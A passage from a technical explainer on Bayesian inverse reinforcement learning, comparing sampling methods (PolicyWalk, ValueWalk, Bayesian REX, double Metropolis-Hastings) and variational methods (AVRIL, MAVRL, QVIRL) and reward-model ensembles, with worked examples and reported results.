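The learner always accepts a step from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 1, and accepts a step from 1 to 2 with probability 0.55. In the long run, the walk moves from 1 to 2 as often as from 2 to 1, so it spends 0.55 times as long at 2 as at 1. This is the ratio of the expression's heights at those two positions, and any constant in front of the expression cancels in it. The average position over a long walk is 0.92, which matches the exact mean from the skew-normal formula to two decimals.

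This rule is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. With $N$ states, the learner walks through lists of $N$ rewards in the same way, but it still needs the likelihood for each proposed list to compute the heights.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir introduced PolicyWalk, an algorithm that avoids most of the planning. Neighbouring reward functions usually have the same or nearly the same best policy, so the learner starts from the previous policy each time it moves to a new reward function.

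| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pick a random list of rewards on a grid with spacing $\delta$ | negligible |
| Find the best policy $\pi$ for it | one full planning problem, at the start only |
| Propose a neighbouring list, with one reward changed by $\delta$ | negligible |
| Compute the Q-values of $\pi$ under the new rewards | linear in the rewards, so no planning |
| Check whether any action now beats the one that $\pi$ takes | one comparison per state and action |
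| If so, improve $\pi$ until no action does | usually a few rounds, each solving $N$ linear equations |
| Accept or reject the proposal | one ratio |

Suppose the teacher carries the cup to the sink, $\beta$ is 10, and the learner's current sample has rewards of 0.8 for the table, 0.7 for the sink and 0.1 for the floor. With $\gamma = 0.95$, using the table has a value of 0.69 and using the sink 0.63, so the best policy uses the table. The demonstration has probability 0.35. The learner then proposes raising the sink's reward to 0.8. This raises the value of using the sink to 0.72, so the learner switches to a policy that uses the sink. The probability of the demonstration rises to 0.57, so the learner accepts the step. It would accept the reverse step with probability 0.61.

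The posterior published by Ramachandran and Amir treats the sum over the teacher's options as a constant, although it depends on the rewards. In the kitchen example, if the learner instead proposes lowering the table's reward from 0.8 to 0.7, the probability of the demonstration should rise from 0.35 to 0.56, because the sink has become the better choice. The result of the published formula doesn't change, because the formula contains only the Q-value of the action the teacher took. A learner that followed it literally would conclude that the sink is good, but not that it is better than the table. Later papers include the sum explicitly.

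The 2007 test used random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated teacher had learned its policy by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best one, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and they led to better policies. In a world of 16 states, PolicyWalk's samples also resembled the set of rewards that produced the same demonstration. Ng and Russell's algorithm was a heuristic from 2000 that returned a single reward function, so the test is weak evidence of how PolicyWalk compares with other Bayesian methods.

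### Walking through values instead of rewards

It is expensive to go from rewards to Q-values, but cheap to go back. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called ValueWalk. The learner proposes a table of Q-values and computes the rewards that would produce it:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

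The learner then uses the rewards to evaluate the prior and the Q-values to evaluate the likelihood. It doesn't have to solve a planning problem, because the proposed Q-values already describe the best actions. If the reward depends only on the state, as with the cup, the learner can propose values for states instead. Suppose it proposes a value of 0.80 for the cup in the sink and 0.78 for holding the cup beside the sink. Lowering the cup is worth $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$, so holding it there must have a reward of 0.02.

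The change of variables stretches some regions of the space and shrinks others, so the learner has to multiply the prior by the determinant of a matrix. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out this factor made no significant difference to the samples.

Slightly smoothing the maximum also lets the learner compute the slope of the posterior with little computation. The learner can then use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope to propose distant points that are still probable. A random walk that ignores the slope produces highly correlated samples if its steps are small, and most of its proposals are rejected if its steps are large.

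Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on square grids with a goal worth 10 in one corner and, in the smallest grid, an unsafe tile worth −30 next to it. In that grid the learners saw 50 demonstrated steps. Speed is in seconds per effective sample, which allows for correlation between samples:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
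| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. The better proposals gave a 13-fold speedup, and sampling values instead of rewards gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the nine-state grid, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two methods' samples for any of the nine rewards, which is consistent with both drawing from the same posterior. Unlike a single estimate, the samples also showed that the goal's reward could be positive or mildly negative, since a teacher may head for the goal to escape unpleasant states. It was negative only in samples where other rewards were negative too.

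For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three simulated control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The baseline was AVRIL, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. With 15 demonstrations, both methods performed nearly as well as the expert, but ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach that level. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

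Before ValueWalk, Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes*, sampled value functions and used them to predict a human Tetris player's moves. They put their prior on the values, whereas ValueWalk puts it on the rewards, which a designer is more likely to have an opinion about.

Researchers still use both walks. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner chooses which demonstrations to request. It samples with PolicyWalk in one environment and with ValueWalk in another, where every state has its own random reward. A variational method was also available, but its uncertainty estimates proved unreliable for choosing demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that MCMC can sample the true posterior but scales poorly to higher dimensions, so it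 fits a distribution over Q-values instead.

### Comparisons on fixed features

A learner can avoid planning during inference if the teacher compares courses of events. The likelihood of a comparison depends only on the total rewards of the two courses, which the learner can add up without knowing how to act. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) build on this in Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which they applied to Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

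Their learner first trains a neural network to describe each screen by 64 numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. The network practises on tasks that need no knowledge of the reward, such as predicting the next screen or how far apart in time two screens are, and also on the teacher's comparisons. The learner then freezes the network and lets the reward be a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$. The total reward of a course of events $\tau$ is

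$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s).$$

The learner computes $\Phi_\tau$ once for each demonstration. With 12 demonstrations, testing a new $w$ then takes 768 multiplications plus the calculation of 66 logistic probabilities, one for each pair of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that a single sample from standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours on a graphics card, because the learner would have to train a new player for each proposed reward.

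The experiments used five games. The learner could not see the score, but it received 12 mediocre demonstrations ranked by their true scores. After inference, it trained one player on the posterior mean reward. One baseline was T-REX (2019), which finds a single best-fitting reward from the same comparisons. The other was GAIL (2016), which imitates demonstrations and was given ten that were about as good as the best of those 12.

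| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three of them. Using the most probable reward instead of the mean made little difference in Breakout but cut the Enduro score to 135. These results date from 2020, the comparison methods are now old, and the rankings contained none of the errors a person would make. The results are stronger evidence that sampling is feasible at this scale than that it produces better players.

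The samples also let the learner estimate how badly a policy might do. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing until the emulator timed out had the highest mean reward over the posterior of the policies tested, 102.5, but a true score of zero. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, while the best partly trained player had a mean of 57.6 and a 5th percentile of 31.5, so a cautious learner would reject the idle policy. In Breakout, the same check wrongly favored the idle policy. Its 5th percentile was 1.0, compared with −370 for a player whose true score was 401, because no demonstration had come near the upper rows of bricks. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked example of each policy, the order reversed.

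In small grid worlds where planning takes little compute, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX when it had more than five optimal demonstrations and nobody had ranked them. Bayesian REX's posterior covers only the weights, so if the frozen features omit something the teacher cares about, no $w$ can express it, and the samples won't reveal the omission. Training the features on the same comparisons that later enter the likelihood uses that evidence twice, which probably makes the posterior somewhat too narrow.

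### Options that the teacher did not choose

Two options per comparison make the sum in the likelihood trivial. A demonstration on a robot arm is harder. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, write the sum over options as

$$Z(\theta) = \int \exp\left(\beta R_\theta(\xi')\right) d\xi',$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward and $\xi'$ runs over all courses of events. They found three shortcuts in earlier work. Some researchers ignore $Z$, some estimate it from randomly chosen courses, and some replace it with its largest term.

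One example is a robot that carries a cup at an angle $s$ between 0 (horizontal) and $\pi/2$ (vertical). A teacher who wants the cup horizontal has the reward $-5(s+1)$, and one who wants it vertical has $-(\pi/2 - s)$. The teacher holds the cup horizontally. With equal priors and $\beta = 1$, the exact probability that the teacher wants it horizontal is 0.95. A learner that ignores the normalizer $Z$ gets 0.03, because the first reward function is lower than the second at every angle. Replacing $Z$ with its largest term gives 0.83. This approximation improves as $\beta$ grows and the best option dominates the sum, while random sampling works better for erratic teachers.

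Hoegerman and Losey avoid $Z$ with an algorithm from statistics called double Metropolis-Hastings. When the learner proposes new parameters $\theta'$, it also runs a second, inner walk to invent a demonstration $\xi'$ of the kind that a teacher with $\theta'$ would give. With $K$ real demonstrations, it accepts $\theta'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(\theta')}{p(\theta)} \exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[R_{\theta'}(\xi_i) - R_{\theta}(\xi_i)\right] - \beta K \left[R_{\theta'}(\xi') - R_{\theta}(\xi')\right]\right)\right\}.$$

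The sum measures how much the new parameters raise the rewards of the real demonstrations, and the last term subtracts the increase for the invented one. Parameters that raise all rewards equally therefore gain no advantage. $Z(\theta)$ and $Z(\theta')$ each appear equally often in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel.

This method gives the correct posterior when there is only one demonstration and the inner draw is exact. With several demonstrations, the learner should generate a separate artificial one for each. Hoegerman and Losey reuse a single artificial demonstration for all $K$, which saves time but makes the walk converge to a slightly different distribution.

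They tested the method on three simulated tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee) with 100 simulated teachers, who each gave three demonstrations. Double Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest average error in all three tasks, both for noisy teachers ($\beta = 5$) and for consistent ones ($\beta = 25$). In their cup example, it took 20% longer than the shortcuts for the same number of steps. The simulated teachers chose according to the same formula that the learner assumed, which favours the method that follows that formula most closely.

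Ten people were then shown a motion and taught it to a real robot arm by pushing the arm. The new method again had lower error than each shortcut, and the arm's movements were closer to the intended ones. Taken together, the methods did better when the learner assumed that each correction built on the one before than when it treated the corrections as independent. That supports the earlier warning about multiplying likelihoods, though only ten people took part, and eight of them had worked with robots.

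All three obstacles occur at once in inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed for learning from a reward function that a designer has written by hand. The learner treats the written weights $\tilde w$ as feedback about the true weights $w$. A designer is more likely to write $\tilde w$ if it leads to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

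$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(\tilde w)\right)}{\int \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \phi(v)\right) dv},$$

where $\phi(v)$ holds the average features of the behaviour that weights $v$ produce there. The teacher's options are all the reward functions the designer could have written, and the learner must solve a planning problem for each one to find $\phi(v)$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited set of alternatives $v$ or replace the integral with one over trajectories, which treats the designer as having given $\beta$ demonstrations. In their test, the designer had considered only dirt, grass and a target, but the robot then faced maps that were 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot that inferred the posterior and planned for the worst sampled weights did so less often, though its advantage shrank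 when it had to rely on a classifier that had never seen lava. This robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

### Has the walk run long enough?

A walk gives the right long-run shares from any starting point, but a learner can only run it for a finite time, and the early samples depend on where it started. The usual practice is to discard those samples and then check the rest.

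One check is to run several walks from different starting points and see whether they agree. Let $W$ be the average variance within a walk and $B$ the variance of the walks' means. For long walks, the statistic

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{\frac{W + B}{W}}$$

is close to 1 if the walks have covered the same ground. Two walks with variance 1 and means of 0 and 0.2 give 1.01. If their means are −2 and 2, they give 3, and the learner should trust neither. Bajgar and colleagues report values of at most 1.01 for every reward on the nine-state grid, after 100 warm-up steps and 1,000 samples.

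The learner should also account for the correlation between samples in its walk. If the correlation between samples $i$ steps apart is $\rho^i$, then $n$ samples determine the mean about as well as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.99$, a million steps are equivalent to about 5,000 independent samples. This explains why Bajgar and colleagues drew a million samples with plain PolicyWalk and only a thousand with the other two methods.

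Singh and colleagues show that sampling can fail in a problem with just seven states and 50 observed actions. Their basic sampler produced an average of −3.56 for one state's value, even after they discarded the first half of the walk, while the correct answer was about −8.4. An improved sampler, which could also shift and rescale all its hidden variables at once, reached the correct answer from a worse starting point.

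Separate peaks are more dangerous because a stuck walk can appear to be working well. Suppose the teacher has made clear that only one of the table and the sink is the right place for the cup, but not which. The posterior has one peak where the table is good and the sink bad, and another where the sink is good and the table bad. If the path between them passes through a single point whose density is a ten-thousandth of the peaks', a walk that moves one point at a time needs about 40,000 steps on average to cross. After 5,000 steps it will most likely have visited only one peak. The samples will be steady and their correlations will look fine, but the learner will be nearly certain of something it should put at even odds, and so will see no reason to ask the teacher.

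Comparing several walks helps only if they start near different peaks. With two equal peaks and random starts, four walks all end up on the same peak an eighth of the time. Following the slope of the posterior doesn't help a walk move between peaks, since in a valley the slope leads back up to a peak.

Ramachandran and Amir say that posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning typically have several peaks. They also prove that, under a uniform prior, PolicyWalk needs a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of states, $N$. The proof rules out deep valleys in the posterior by assuming that no reward is larger than about $1/N$. With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\beta = 1$, two Q-values can then differ by at most 0.4, so the teacher favours the best action over the worst by odds of no more than three to two. Shrinking the rewards at a fixed $\beta$ makes the teacher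 less reliable, and if $\beta$ rises to compensate, the bound in the proof grows exponentially with $N$. The assumption is therefore a real restriction, although they argue that it isn't because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. The speed guarantee covers teachers whose demonstrations reveal little, and a learner with an informative teacher has to rely on checks that can miss a peak.

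## Approximating the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution

Sampling can take thousands of steps and still miss a peak of the posterior. A learner can instead choose a simple family of distributions and search for the member that best matches the posterior. This optimisation is usually much faster than sampling, but it can only capture features of the posterior that the family can represent.

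### A single best reward function

At one extreme, the learner keeps only one reward function and discards the posterior's spread. Maximum likelihood selects the reward function that makes the feedback most probable. If the learner also takes the prior into account, it selects the reward function at the posterior's peak.

Developers usually train reward models for language models this way. People compare pairs of answers, and, as Baur and colleagues note, the developers fit a neural network with the Bradley-Terry model or something similar. If $A_i$ is the answer that the person preferred in comparison $i$ and $B_i$ is the other one, training minimises

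$$-\sum_i \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A_i) - R(B_i))}}.$$

The trained network gives each answer a number but doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a teacher compares the sink with the table ten times and names the sink nine times. With $\beta = 1$, the most likely difference in reward is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, the same as if the teacher had named the sink 900 times out of 1,000. If the teacher answers only once, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so the size of the estimate depends on the prior or on when training stops.

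The posterior's peak also depends on which variable the designer uses to represent the unknown. After the seven good presses and three bad ones in the earlier example, the most probable press rate is 0.70, which corresponds to a reward of 0.92. But the density over rewards peaks at 0.85, because changing variables stretches some parts of the scale more than others. The mean reward is 0.88 either way.

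### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation adds a measure of spread. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature at that peak, so a sharper peak gives a smaller variance. With a flat prior, the ten answers above give a standard deviation of 1.05, and the thousand answers give 0.11.

Now take the single probit comparison from earlier, in which the teacher preferred the sink and the difference $d = R(S) - R(T)$ had a normal prior with variance 2. The logarithm of the posterior density is

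$$\ln p(d \mid S \succ T) = -\frac{d^2}{4} + \ln \Phi(d) + \text{constant}.$$

Writing $h(d) = \phi(d)/\Phi(d)$, the slope is $-d/2 + h(d)$, which is zero at $d = 0.77$. The curvature at that point, with its sign reversed, is

$$\frac12 + h(d)\,\bigl(d + h(d)\bigr) = 0.94.$$

The variance is the reciprocal, 1.06, so the standard deviation is 1.03. The approximation has a mean of 0.77 and gives a probability of 0.77 that the sink is better. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 1.07, and gives a probability of 0.80.

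The error arises because the exact density is skewed to the right, so its mean lies to the right of its peak. A symmetric curve centred on the peak puts too little probability in the right-hand tail and too much on the left. It gives a probability of 0.015 that the sink is better by more than 3, less than half the exact figure of 0.034.

Laplace's method is still useful when a rough answer is enough. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* uses it to choose the prior's length scale, which requires evaluating the normalising constant many times, and then samples from the posterior itself. With $N$ unknowns, however, the learner has to invert an $N \times N$ curvature matrix. This is easy for 64 feature weights, but for a network with a million parameters the matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries.

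### Fitting the whole distribution

Variational inference takes account of the whole posterior instead of the neighbourhood of its peak. The designer chooses a family of distributions $q$, such as all normal distributions, and the learner looks for the member with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln q(R) - \ln p(R \mid \mathcal{D})\right],$$

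where $\mathcal{D}$ is all the feedback. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It contains the posterior's normalising constant, which the learner can't compute, but this constant is the same for every $q$. The learner can therefore maximise what remains, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

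The first term is high if $q$ gives high probability to reward functions that explain the feedback. The second penalises differences between $q$ and the prior. The sum is called a lower bound because it never exceeds the logarithm of the normalising constant.

To improve a normal $q$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the learner writes each sampled reward as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal. It can then work out how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ affects the ELBO and adjust both by gradient ascent.

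For the probit comparison, the two approximations compare with the exact posterior as follows:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | $P(d > 0)$ | $P(d < -1)$ | $P(d > 3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| Variational | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Exact | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.034 |

The variational fit has an ELBO of −0.699, just below the true log evidence of $\ln \frac12 = -0.693$. Both approximations are normal distributions, so Laplace's error in the mean comes from where it centres the curve rather than from the choice of family. However, no normal distribution can match both tails of a skewed posterior.

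Two separate peaks cause more trouble, because the divergence heavily penalises a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, such as the valley between the peaks. When the posterior is split between the table and the sink, as in the earlier example, a fitted normal distribution will usually cover only one peak. The learner is then as overconfident as one whose random walk got stuck.

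### One set of Q-values for every reward function

With demonstrations, the planning problem returns. The ELBO requires the Q-values of each sampled reward function, and gradient ascent requires the rate at which those Q-values change with the rewards. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both calculations with a method called AVRIL. One neural network, the encoder, gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each state, or of each state and action. A second network gives a single table of Q-values. For each demonstrated step, from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, training maximises the sum of three terms:

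$$\ln \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(R(s,a)) \,\|\, \text{prior}\bigr) \;+\; \lambda \ln q\bigl(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

The first term fits the Q-values to the teacher's actions, and the second keeps the rewards close to the prior. In the third, $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ is the reward that the Q-values imply for this step, and the term is high if the encoder assigns that reward a high probability. The designer sets its weight $\lambda$. Training takes a single run, without planning or access to the environment. Chan and van der Schaar concede that the shortcut is theoretically suspect, since every reward function has its own Q-values.

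AVRIL is intended for medicine, where a learner cannot try out treatments on patients. Its main test used daily records from intensive care. The learner had to predict whether doctors put a patient on a ventilator, and in a harder version whether they also gave antibiotics. In both versions, AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision when compared with five others, including plain imitation. The reward it inferred for ventilation rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. In three simulated control tasks, it reached the demonstrator's level with at most 15 demonstrations, though some imitation methods needed fewer.

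None of this tests the spread of the rewards, which is what distinguishes the method from a point estimate. In AVRIL's objective, the demonstrations reach the encoder only through the term with $\lambda$. Take a step whose implied reward is zero, under a standard normal prior. The parts of the objective that depend on the encoder's variance $\sigma^2$ are

$$-\frac12\left(\sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2\right) - \frac{\lambda}{2} \ln \sigma^2,$$

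and their maximum is at $\sigma^2 = 1 - \lambda$. In this case the designer's choice of $\lambda$ alone fixes the spread, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 the spread shrinks to nothing.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports this behaviour in a version of AVRIL adapted to known transition probabilities and tested on a grid of nine states. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five states where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it was below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rewards essentially returned to the prior.

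### Several kinds of feedback at once

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, extends AVRIL's design to comparisons, ratings and stops. At each training step, the learner draws rewards from the encoder and sums them along a trajectory to compute the likelihoods of comparisons and ratings. It uses the Q-value network to compute the likelihoods of demonstrations and stops. It adds the logarithms of all these likelihoods, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much a rating counts relative to a demonstration.

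Its model of ratings allows for a teacher who never gives full marks. If $\psi_1 < \psi_2 < \dots$ are cutpoints on the reward scale, a course of events $\xi$ gets rating $k$ with probability $\Lambda(\psi_k - R(\xi)) - \Lambda(\psi_{k-1} - R(\xi))$. With cutpoints at −1 and 1, a course of events with total reward 0.5 gets the lowest of three ratings with probability 0.18, the middle one with 0.44 and the highest with 0.38. Raising the top cutpoint makes the highest rating less likely without changing the reward.

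The teacher stops the robot at any given step with probability $1 - e^{-cG}$, where $c$ is the teacher's strictness and $G$ is the total amount by which the robot's actions so far have fallen short of the best ones, with older mistakes discounted. If $c = 1$ and the robot makes a single mistake, falling short by 0.5, the teacher stops it immediately with probability 0.39. With the discount used in the simulations, the mistake counts a tenth as much one step later, and the probability of a stop at that step is 0.05.

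Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback on three grids and three control tasks. They trained a policy on each inferred reward and scored it from 0 (random) to 100 (trained on the true reward). In the main test, the learner with all four kinds of feedback simply had more feedback. On a grid, it combined 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while each rival had only one of these sets. A second test gave every learner the same total, 64 pieces or 256 for Lunar Lander:

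| Task | Best single kind | All four | Best single kind, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

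On the grids, combining all four kinds of feedback loses most of its advantage when the total amount of feedback is the same. Some pairs did better than all four together, and one pair reached 99.1 on the grid with a cliff. The results support adding a second kind of feedback without reducing the first, but not dividing a fixed amount of feedback among all four kinds.

A training run on a grid took under five seconds with this method, compared with about 155 seconds for MCMC, and Baur and colleagues report comparable or better policies. Training a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and averaging the results did much worse, at 54.9 on the grid with a cliff.

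The spread of the rewards is less trustworthy. MAVRL has weights on both the prior term and the term that ties rewards to Q-values. In the test with equal totals, Baur and colleagues chose these weights by the true returns of the resulting policies, which a learner with only a teacher's feedback can't observe. The encoder also treats the errors in different rewards as independent, although a comparison makes the rewards of two states depend on each other. For the single probit comparison, the best fit with independent normal distributions understates the standard deviation of each reward (0.85 instead of 0.89) and overstates that of their difference (1.20 instead of 1.07), which is the only quantity the teacher gave feedback on.

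### A distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL) models uncertainty in the Q-values themselves. For each state and action, a network produces a mean, a standard deviation and a short vector. The closer two vectors are, the more strongly the corresponding Q-values are correlated. Together, these outputs define a joint normal distribution over all Q-values. The rewards then follow from the equation that ValueWalk uses.

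That equation contains the largest Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several normal variables isn't normal. QVIRL therefore approximates it with a method that Clark published in 1961. The method computes the exact mean and variance of the larger of two Q-values, treats that maximum as normal, and then repeats the step with the maximum and the next action's Q-value. For two actions with independent standard normal Q-values, the maximum has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83, compared with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if the learner used only one of the actions.

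The likelihood also needs an approximation, since the learner has to average the teacher's choice probabilities over uncertain Q-values. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the Q-values of two actions each have a standard deviation of 1, with means that differ by 1. The approximate probability that the teacher chooses the action with the higher mean is 0.75 if the Q-values are independent and 0.86 if their correlation is 0.9, which is close to the 0.88 the learner would get if it knew the Q-values exactly. Correlations matter because the teacher's choices depend only on differences between Q-values.

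Training then maximises the logarithm of these averaged probabilities, minus the divergence of the implied rewards from the prior. The ELBO averages the logarithms instead. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so QVIRL's objective isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, and the quality of the fit has to be checked by experiment.

The main check used 100 random grids of 64 states, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps. ValueWalk's samples were the reference, and AVRIL used the $\lambda$ that had worked best on ten other grids. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

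| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Teacher's choice probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Return when planning with the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return in the worst 10% of cases, cautious policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

The last row shows how policies that plan for worst cases score on the worst cases from ValueWalk's posterior. QVIRL's cautious policy did hardly better than its ordinary one, which scored 49.0. The researchers take the gap between QVIRL and ValueWalk as a sign that QVIRL's fit is less accurate in the tails, as one would expect from a normal distribution. A designer who wants to rule out rare disasters should therefore rely on QVIRL less than the first two rows suggest.

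QVIRL also learns from raw screen images, which no earlier Bayesian method for demonstrations had done. With 20 demonstrations it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. There is no reference posterior for these games, so the calibration result comes only from the grids. On the grids, Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the likelihood and the prior, but in tasks with continuous states, QVIRL uses only batches of states and multiplies the prior term by a weight that the designer picks, so the posterior's spread again depends partly on a setting.

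### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of large reward models often train several models instead of fitting a distribution. The models start from different random weights, and are sometimes trained on different parts of the data. They should agree where the feedback determines the reward. Elsewhere they generalise differently, so their disagreement gives a rough idea of how uncertain the reward is.

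How well this matches a posterior depends on how the models are trained. In the earlier example, with a rating of 1.0, noise variance 0.5 and a standard normal prior, the exact posterior had mean 0.67 and variance 0.33. Models trained only to fit the rating all arrive at 1.0, wherever they started, so they show no disagreement. If each model is also pulled towards its own random draw from the prior, the models have the right mean but a variance of only 0.11. To get the right variance, the designer must also add fresh noise to the rating for each model. A model with draw $g$ and noise $e$ then settles on $(g + 2(1 + e))/3$, which has variance $(1 + 4 \times 0.5)/9 = 0.33$. For neural networks, this match is only approximate.

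*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that solve problems step by step. A process reward model scores an unfinished solution by the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. To produce the training data, a language model completes each unfinished solution $N$ times and a checker counts the number of correct results, $K$. The inference is the same, although this feedback measures correctness rather than anyone's preferences.

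Their method, BayesianPRM, puts several small scoring networks on top of one shared language model. Each is paired with a fixed random network that keeps the scores from becoming identical. If network $m$ gives the score $r_m$, its weight in the final average is proportional to

$$\left[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{N-K}\right]^{1/\tau_1} e^{-r_m/\tau_2}.$$

The term in brackets is the likelihood of the counts, and the designer chooses $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Suppose three networks give scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two of four completions are correct. The plain average is 0.60. Weighting by the likelihood with $\tau_1 = 1$ lowers it to 0.50, and including the last factor with $\tau_2 = 0.5$ lowers it to 0.44. A new problem has no counts, so another network, trained on held-out data, predicts the likelihood weights.

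Qiao and colleagues add the last factor, which isn't evidence about the problem, because the scores would otherwise be too optimistic. A strong model often produces the training completions, while a weaker one solves the test problems.

They tested the method on four sets of problems with images. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers when the reward model picks the best of 16 attempts:

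| | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | – | 51.8 |
| Most common answer among the 16 | – | 54.3 |
| Standard process reward model | 0.257 | 55.0 |
| BetaPRM, which predicts a Beta distribution | 0.286 | 55.7 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 56.5 |

BayesianPRM is better calibrated than the standard model, but its predictions are still off by 19 percentage points on average. BetaPRM, which also models uncertainty, is worse calibrated than the standard model, so adding a distribution doesn't guarantee better calibration. Removing the pessimistic factor lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between training runs. These scores also measure only the weighted average, so they can't be used to tell whether the networks disagree most where that average is most wrong.

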